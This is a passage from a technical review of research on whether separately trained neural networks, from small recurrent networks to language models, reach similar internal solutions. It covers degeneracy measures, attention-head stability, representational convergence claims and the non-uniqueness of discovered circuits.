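Huang and colleagues stopped training when the networks reached the same low loss, then measured solution degeneracy, the variety of internal solutions among them, in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next activity from its recent activity, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to make the matrices as similar as possible.

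| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex or numerous connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row shows the main result. Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding channels and, for the comparison task, by lengthening the delay or also requiring the size of the difference. Each change made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights less similar. This supports the contravariance principle for dynamics, but not for weights. It also fits the shared-algorithm view, which predicts that networks can perform the same computation with different connections.

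Part of the explanation is feature learning, the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on its initial random ones. Harder tasks required more feature learning, so the weights moved further from their initial values and differed more between networks. When Huang and colleagues increased feature learning without changing the task, the networks' dynamics again became more similar and their weights less similar. But similar dynamics on the training task do not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. The networks' behaviour on longer trials became more varied, perhaps because they had fitted the training trials too closely.

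The divergence in weights may be smaller than it looks. The distance measure does not adjust for the overall size of the weights, so the distance can grow simply because the weights do. The measure also counts some equivalent networks as different. These networks use tanh, and negating the input to tanh negates its output. Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

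The convergence in dynamics also has limits. When Huang and colleagues compared representations using a variant of CCA, the representations did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Adding channels is also a narrow way to make the task harder, because it mostly adds copies of the same problem.

Widening the networks here made their solutions less varied when the strength of feature learning stayed the same, contrary to Cao and Yamins's expectation that spare capacity would allow more varied solutions. Without that control, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

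The last row of the table covers two penalties that Huang and colleagues added to the loss. One drives individual weights to zero, and the other favours recurrent weight matrices built from a few simple patterns. Both made the networks more alike at all three levels, so a designer has some control over consistency across runs. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that researchers looking for shared mechanisms use large networks, such penalties or harder tasks, and that those studying individual differences use small networks or weak feature learning.

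### Distinct types of solution

An average distance can fall even if the networks still belong to a few distinct types. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such types in a network with two units and four weights. Its activity starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten time units later. The loss measures only the activity at that moment. Among 10,000 trained networks, some settled near the target, some passed near it in an endless loop, and some passed through it once and then faded to zero. The starting weights determined which type a network became.

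Turner and colleagues found similar variety in three larger tasks, training 400 networks for each. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks used the same path of activity to measure both intervals, and others used a different path for each. When the researchers reduced each network to a diagram of its possible states and transitions, the 400 networks for a task fell into a handful of types. Networks with identical settings could end up in different types, so the variation did not come only from differences in settings.

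*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* reported fixed points shared across networks, whereas Turner and colleagues found that their networks reached different solutions. They attribute the contrast to their choice of tasks and to their use of unfamiliar inputs, which exposed differences that the training inputs had hidden. A network can keep time in several good ways, but remembering a few on-off values has an obvious solution, which is to store them in stable resting states.

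Separately trained networks can also be consistent in one respect and vary in another. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch their average activity between four rhythms, using a loss that measured only how much of the output's power fell in the requested frequency band. In every run, the slowest rhythm relied on its own population of units. But the networks varied in how they switched between a given pair of rhythms. They could bring in different units, shift the average level of activity, or change the timing between units so that some rhythms cancelled out in the average.

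### Solutions that ordinary training misses

For some tasks, separately trained networks find the same solution so reliably that researchers have to push them toward different ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* did this by penalizing a new network when its activity could predict the activity of earlier networks. If the penalty had instead applied when the earlier networks' activity could predict the new network's, the new network could have kept the old solution and hidden it by adding irrelevant activity. The penalty also excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because any network that does the task must share it.

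All 40 networks trained normally on each task, with ten random seeds at each of four starting scales, learned the standard solution. In one task, the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other, depending on a cue. The standard solution stores the running total as a position along one of two lines of resting states. The penalised networks oscillated instead, and the shape of the oscillation indicated which signal to add up. In a second task, the network must remember an angle. The standard solution stores the angle as a fixed position on a ring, while the alternative stored it in activity that rotated throughout the delay.

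The alternatives did better only in some conditions. One remembered angles better than the standard networks when the noise was high and the wait was long, but clearly worse when the wait was short. Another was moderately better at adding up very noisy signals. Under the training conditions, the standard networks usually did better, and the alternatives' outputs on an on-off memory task had slight but visible flaws. The solutions therefore do not have quite equal loss, and this difference may explain part of the preference for the standard ones. Still, networks with a very different mechanism performed nearly as well.

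### What efficiency and noise favour

A simpler task makes it easier to see why standard training prefers persistent memory. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) study a linear network that receives a number and must output it after a delay τ. Nothing constrains the output at any other time, so many solutions exist. They compare these solutions by weight size, total activity, and sensitivity to noise.

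Small weights favour the simplest memory, in which the network holds the number in a single pattern of activity that sustains itself through the delay. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds essentially the same solution, even without a penalty on the weights.

Minimising activity favours a quite different solution, in which the network passes a faint signal along a chain of patterns and amplifies it as the time to respond approaches. Activity therefore stays low during the wait. With N units, the activity penalty cannot fall below τ/N, so a longer chain can have a lower penalty. But the chain needs large weights and also amplifies noise.

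Qian and Pehlevan prove that this last cost is unavoidable. Let x(t) be the activity at time t for an input of 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small nudge to each unit at that time would change the final output. For the network to reproduce its input, the dot product of the two must equal 1 throughout the delay. A faint signal therefore requires a high sensitivity. Adding up the squared lengths of x and q over time gives an activity cost and a noise cost, with

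activity cost × noise cost ≥ τ²

For a delay of 10, a network with an activity cost of 5 must have a noise cost of at least 20.

The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights stored the memory in stable resting states. When the penalty on activity was strong enough, these states disappeared and the networks produced a precisely timed burst of activity instead. Networks trained with an intermediate penalty and some noise best matched recordings from the motor cortex of mice. So even for a task this simple, a brain and a network trained in the standard way may have different mechanisms because they are under different pressures.

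Separate training runs agree on this task because they share a preference for small weights, not because the task leaves no alternative.

### How far toy tasks carry the argument

No single view fits the results on all these tasks. The modular addition results support the view that networks learn a shared algorithm, though only at a fairly abstract level. The timing and rhythm results support the view that training leaves the mechanism open, since networks trained with identical settings reached different types of solution. The trend in the dynamics that Huang and colleagues reported is the best evidence for the demanding-task view, but the memory networks count against it because they closely resemble one another on easy tasks, where it predicts variety.

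The number of good strategies may matter more than difficulty. A task can be easy and still have one solution that training is much more likely to reach than any other, as the memory task does, or it can have several that training is about equally likely to reach, as the timing task does. Researchers chose most of these tasks because they have a clean, recognisable solution, so agreement is probably more common among them than it would be in a random sample of tasks. Everyday language has no single solution of this kind, and a network trained on it must do many things at once.

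Research on modular addition also gives reason for caution about claims that two large models share an algorithm, which rest on far less complete evidence. At p = 59, the task has only 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers could examine every weight. Even so, the leading account of how networks solve it changed several times between 2023 and 2025, and each account had experimental support.

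## Whether language models trained separately agree inside

Language models are too large for researchers to trace every step as they did for modular addition, so comparisons between separately trained models rely on partial measures. Some researchers match individual components, and others compare the activity of whole layers.

### Matching attention heads

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and these weights set how much information the head draws from each. For a prompt of n tokens, the weights form an n-by-n table called the head's attention pattern. The rows and columns are tokens of the prompt, so researchers can compare patterns from two networks without first aligning the networks' coordinates.

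Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used these patterns to ask whether two teams that trained the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same heads. They trained 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small models, made up of 12 designs each trained with two optimisers. The designs had two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half lacked the feed-forward layers that normally follow each attention layer. They trained each of these 24 configurations from 50 random seeds. The other two configurations were GPT-2-small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, trained five times with each optimiser.

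To score a head in a reference run, they gave all the runs the same 100 prompts. For each other run, they computed the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of every head in the same layer, averaged it over the prompts, and kept the best match. The head's stability is the average of these best matches over all the other runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to be matched with heads in any layer raised the scores slightly, but the middle layers were still the least stable.

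A score of 0.70 is a weaker match than it sounds. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads score above zero. Suppose one head attends evenly to all the tokens so far and another attends only to the previous token. For a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall may come from this shrinking baseline.

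The high scores in the early and late layers may also partly reflect how similar the heads within those layers are, since a head is easier to match when a layer contains many near-duplicates. Heads in the middle layers are the most distinct. The measure can also match two reference heads to the same head in another run, so it can miss cases where one run uses two heads for a task and another uses one.

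An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on. Two heads that attend to the subject of a sentence would match perfectly even if they copied different things about it. Conversely, if two runs divide the same work differently among their heads, every head may match poorly even though the layers as a whole do the same thing. The measure also leaves out the feed-forward layers.

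### What the unstable heads contribute

Disagreement between runs matters more if the unstable heads affect the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues ablated each head in the reference run, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and found that in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to matter more. This evidence is thin, because they describe the correlations within layers as "small and somewhat noisy", and each correlation covers only the 8 to 16 heads of one layer in one run. With eight heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

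The residual stream was much more consistent across runs than the heads that feed into it, and Bali and colleagues suggest it may be a better place to look for universal circuits. But they measured the residual stream with CKA, which compares whole layers and ignores rotation, whereas each head had to match one other head, so the two scores are on different scales. Applying CKA to the combined output of all the heads in a layer would give a fairer comparison.

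Their comparison of optimisers is more informative about causes. Adam is a standard form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, and AdamW adds weight decay. With AdamW, the heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, perhaps because weight decay keeps the attention weights from growing large. Shallow models with feed-forward layers gained little stability. How well the models predicted held-out text hardly changed. The architecture, data and output loss were the same under both optimisers, so they cannot explain the difference in agreement.

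### The same development with different heads

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared the overall organisation of models from four training runs and found much more agreement. The runs differed in initial weights and in the order of the training data. Each model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no feed-forward layers.

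For each head, the researchers made small random changes to the weights and recorded whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of a particular token more than average. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head. They then drew a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar numbers close together, and repeated this at several points in training.

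The four final maps look alike. Each has a long body, with the ends of words along one side and repeated phrases along the other, and a fin made of spaces that follow other spaces. The body thickens when the model learns induction, the ability to continue a sequence it has already seen. After "the cat … the", for example, the model predicts "cat". In the usual circuit, one head records the token before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "the" and copy it.

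Earlier work had identified the heads in this circuit for all four runs. In the table, the first number is the layer, counted from 0, and the second is the head.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1 and 0:4 | 1:6 and 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

Two runs divide each role between two heads, while the others use one head per role. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but reordering them cannot remove this difference. The runs use the same strategy but spread it across different numbers of heads, as the shared-algorithm view predicts.

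In runs 1 and 2, a cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the body during training and later rejoined it, while in runs 3 and 4 it never broke away. All four runs ended with a fin.

Wang and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and the maps omit much of what the heads do. In the first run, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation between tokens, and it mostly reflects whether the heads in general favour or suppress a token. The numbers also depend on how well the model predicts each token, so models with similar behaviour may have similar maps for that reason alone. The model is also small, and in Bali and colleagues' experiments the gap between stable and unstable layers was narrowest in shallow models. Larger models show some sign of shared development. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that may help with ambiguous words appeared on similar schedules in Pythia-14M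 and Pythia-410M, two language models of different sizes.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim of agreement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that the representations in networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is a version of the contravariance principle that measures difficulty by the number of tasks. They also argue that larger models can compute more functions, so two large models are more likely to be able to reach the same best solution.

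Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed best on a range of new tasks had the most similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each item, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

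The agreement was small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135. This is well above the chance score of about 0.01, but it means that the two models shared only between one and two of their ten neighbours on average.

### Why larger models get higher scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects similarity scores for width and depth, because both raise the level that a score reaches by chance. If someone shuffles the captions so that each image is paired with the wrong one, CKA does not fall to zero. Its average over all shuffles of n items is

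√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's activity spreads. With 1,024 items, the chance score is 0.02 if both numbers are 20 and 0.20 if both are 200. The chance score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the model.

Model depth affects the reported score because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

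The proposed correction repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data. It applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, finds the highest score over all pairs of layers, and does this many times. If t is the level that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, a raw score s becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a larger pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.09, so an apparent rise becomes a fall.

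Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the overlap expected by chance is low and does not grow with width. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no alignment after correction. The models' representations therefore matched to some extent in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

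Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They model each representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item. Items that share many attributes are then neighbours in every good model, but distances can differ between models because each may weight the attributes differently. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance explains the whole effect of width. A wider layer has room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another, which could make wide models genuinely more alike. This objection applies more to the chance explanation than to the shuffling correction, which uses the models' actual activations and does not assume they are random.

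### How local the surviving agreement is

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very close to it. When Koepke and colleagues gave the models 15 million items to choose from, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might now reasonably pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption that names the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that the upward trend with language ability levels off for recent models.

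Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test is stricter. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed roughly stable.

Their experiment also included separately trained language models. When they increased the number of items from 256 to 16,384 while still counting ten neighbours, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91%. The fitted trends imply a fall of nearly 60% for pairs of vision models, but only about 4% for four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed in their random seed. Runs of the same language model therefore agree on fine detail more closely than vision and language models do.

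### Whether global agreement really disappears

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply from September 2026, tests global structure without comparing distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap remained after the correction in all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size.

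A further test gave less credit for a shared link when its length differed between the models. Under a mild penalty, which leaves 91% of the credit for a 10% difference in length, the neighbour score fell to 86% of its original value. Under a penalty ten times as strict, which leaves 39% of the credit for the same difference, it fell to 39%. The lengths of shared links therefore seem to differ by roughly 10%. The score's growth with model size also flattened as the penalty became stricter.

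The tree captures less global structure than it seems to, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, as Shi and colleagues point out. In their vision-language pairs, these links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but showed no established trend with model size.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued mainly that the correction itself can remove a global trend. The threshold t depends on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers, which tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions. The highest real score may come from a different pair, so a real match between two low-dimensional layers can lose most of its score because other layers have a high chance score. The team tested this in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between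 model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. The trend also remained under a version of CKA with a chance level of zero.

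This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depend on routine choices in how researchers prepare the activations, which can reverse even the result that survived the original correction. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues omitted the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

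### Separating the loss from data and architecture

Similarity between models is evidence about the loss only if the loss caused it. Runs that differ only in their seed share a loss, a training set and an architecture, and any of these could make them alike. Wang and colleagues attribute the body plan shared by their four runs to the architecture and the data, but all four runs have the same architecture and data, so comparing them cannot test this. Schiffman found a grammatical agreement axis in six language models, but its cause is also unclear, since all six are transformers trained on large amounts of text. Differences between seeds are easier to interpret, because they show that the loss, the data and the architecture together do not fully determine a model's internals.

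Comparing untrained models shows how much similarity exists before the loss has any effect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score between trained transformers is therefore poor evidence that training made them similar. Training could still be responsible for some of what they share, even though the score falls. It could replace one shared structure with another that is less uniform but more useful, as it did when Schiffman's small transformers learned their code for the current symbol.

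Comparisons of finished models can suggest a cause for their similarity but rarely isolate it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architectural family predicted alignment better than training organisation or data source, but cautions that architecture tends to go together with particular data and tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites similar representations in networks trained on two different image collections, which suggests that the exact data need not match. But both collections consist of ordinary photographs, so they share many regularities.

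Bangachev and colleagues found more direct evidence that data affects alignment. They compared language models with text-embedding models and found that frequent words aligned better than rare ones. Each comparison used the same two models for every word, so architecture and loss could not explain the difference between words. The likely cause is the amount of training data for each word, although frequent words also tend to be shorter and to have different kinds of meaning.

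To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers have to change it and hold everything else fixed. Huh and colleagues report one comparison that comes close. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, aligned well with language models, but the alignment fell after further training to classify images. The architecture stayed the same, so the drop came from the further training, which changed both the data and the loss.

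In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive losses, which favour similar representations for related inputs, on data from the same source. With about 17 billion training examples, the two learners ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically in 94 of 96 pairs. The distances themselves stayed different however much data the learners received. Learners trained with different losses can therefore agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. This does not explain the mismatch between the real vision and language models, because a distortion that preserved the order of distances accounted for less than 10% of it in every pair that Shi and colleagues examined.

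For language models, the loss and the data are also hard to separate in principle, because the same loss formula rewards different predictions when the training text differs. Researchers can still vary the text while keeping the formula and the architecture fixed. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the open DataDecide model families, which suit this test because they include one set of seeds trained on the C4 text collection and another trained on Dolma. If two C4 models matched each other much better than a C4 model matched a Dolma model, the text would account for part of the agreement between seeds, whereas if they matched no better, the particular text would matter little.

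## Whether a single trained network has one path for a task

Even if every training run produced the same network, that network might use different internal paths for different prompts. Most of the evidence comes from studies of circuits. Repeated searches of a single network have found many circuits for the same task, although researchers often refer to *the* circuit for a task.

### How automated circuit discovery works

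Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching one component at a time. Programs now do most of this work. A widely used one, ACDC, works in four steps:

1. Draw the network as a graph. Each attention head and feed-forward layer is a node, and a connection joins two nodes if the second can read what the first adds to the residual stream. Pythia-410M has 80,581 connections.
2. Collect prompts for the task, and pair each with a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer.
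3. Take one connection at a time and patch in the signal it carries on the corrupted prompt. If the output probabilities stay within a chosen distance of the full network's, drop the connection for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Test the remaining connections on new prompts while all the others carry corrupted signals.

Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, average the estimates over the prompts, and keep the highest-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this averaging assumes the network processes every prompt the same way. These methods return one circuit whether or not that is true.

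### Several paths or several descriptions

Suppose two components each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer scores 1. Removing either component leaves the right answer ahead, but removing both does not. A search that removes every component it can without changing the answer will drop whichever of the two it tests first and keep the other. Two searches that test them in different orders will find circuits that share no components, although the network always adds both contributions.

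Now suppose one component works only on questions and the other only on statements. Searches on the two kinds of sentence will again return circuits with nothing in common, but this time the network does have two paths.

The overlap between the circuits is zero whether the network always uses both components or has a separate path for each set of prompts. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts distinguishes the two cases, because each circuit works on those prompts in the first case and fails in the second.

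### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subset of the network on its own, and 85 subsets computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. There are so many because the same unit can be read as different gates, depending on which activity levels count as "on". For example, a unit that sums two binary inputs has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate.

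Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network gave no unique answer either. A network can compute XOR by combining "A or B" with "not both", or by combining "A but not B" with "B but not A". Méloux and colleagues found both algorithms in the same network, in 159 different placements that each passed the patching test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. The number fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that more tasks leave fewer solutions, but the solutions here are descriptions of a single network.

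These counts mostly measure how permissive the tests are. The network has only one set of weights, and all its units run together on any input. A subset counts as a circuit if it gives the right answers alone, so adding one harmless connection to a circuit produces a second circuit. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong interpretation has few ways to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be tolerable if the goal is only to predict or control behaviour. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

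### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar variety in GPT-2. The task was indirect object identification, where the model must supply the name that has not been repeated. Their method learns an on-off switch for each connection and penalises a new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. It produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared only 96 connections, though random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the repeated one on every test prompt.

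Chen and colleagues conclude that many separate mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, but one of their own checks casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the rate for guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit and the rest of the network were still in place. Either the few connections the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. Because the search can set some 32,500 switches, it may be assembling a new small network from GPT-2's parts instead of finding a path that GPT-2 uses.

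A stricter test would exclude circuits that work only in isolation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. They apply the test to pieces of weight matrices in a four-layer language model, and the pieces they find in attention layers typically span several heads. A search over whole heads could therefore split one operation into several, which is another way to get many circuits from one process.

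### Rare words and common words

The most thorough transfer tests come from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and the four bands had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew on all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training text. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

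Some results suggested that the circuits were specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models, rarer words had larger circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Circuit size may explain much of this gap, because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones.

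To test for specialisation directly, they started from a strict core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition. If these connections were specialised, they should mainly improve accuracy on words from their own band. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain carried over to the other conditions.

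| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the strict core | Gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. The same number of random connections raised it by one point. A looser core, made of connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

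Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit did about as well on the other searches' test prompts as on its own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched activations from one band's prompts into another's, the output followed the patched-in prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. These results are consistent with a network that always adds up both contributions, where each search finds one of several sufficient sets of connections.

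The usual way of scoring a circuit, used in many studies, keeps *all* the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Scored this way, the strict core of Pythia-1.4B reaches about 97% accuracy, compared with about 12% when it has only its own connections. The looser score was 22 to 85 points higher, depending on the model. A researcher who used it would think the strict core was nearly complete, and would have no reason to notice that many different sets of connections can complete it.

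### What the transfer test could miss

A finding of no difference is informative only if the method can detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that six of them used attention heads for copying and feed-forward layers for the table. In those six, circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two paths, at least when they run through different kinds of component.

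A small amount of real specialisation remains possible. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found an advantage in every model, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the patching procedure, because the advantage vanished when they set the removed connections to zero instead. But that change left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. A third procedure, which substitutes average activations, found no significant advantage either, although the gain that carried over in Pythia-1.4B dropped to 66%.

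ACDC also keeps or drops each connection for the whole prompt at once, so it cannot detect differences in where in the prompt the model uses that connection. Frequency did have one clear effect on the layer at which predictions settled, which was later for rare words than for common ones.

A smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over. Only one of the five models showed a significant same-band advantage (1.9 points).

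### Circuits that fail to transfer

Word frequency is a mild change, but when the prompt changes more, a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another. Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested each version's circuit on related versions in three language models. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

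In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. A circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. For sequence completion, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Sequence completion is close to the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

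The seven cases where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence here for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. Rai and colleagues ran only one search per version, so some failures could be due to chance variation in the search, though the near-perfect transfer between repeated searches on the copying task suggests that this effect is small.

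They also showed the opposite error, mistaking two mechanisms for one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition problems scored −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with no circuit. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Almost all of its connections were also in one or both of those circuits. A circuit with a high score may therefore contain one mechanism or two.

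Whether circuits seem consistent also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are barely specific to a task. Performance on a task drops about as much when researchers ablate an unrelated task's circuit as when they ablate the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons are task-specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons recur across examples of the same task.

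### The same head with different signals

If averaging over prompts can merge two mechanisms, one remedy is to trace each prompt separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect object identification. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it identifies which earlier components made the head attend where it did, and along which directions in the residual stream, then repeats the process for those components. The whole trace comes from one ordinary pass through the model rather than a pruning search, so search order cannot cause differences between prompts.

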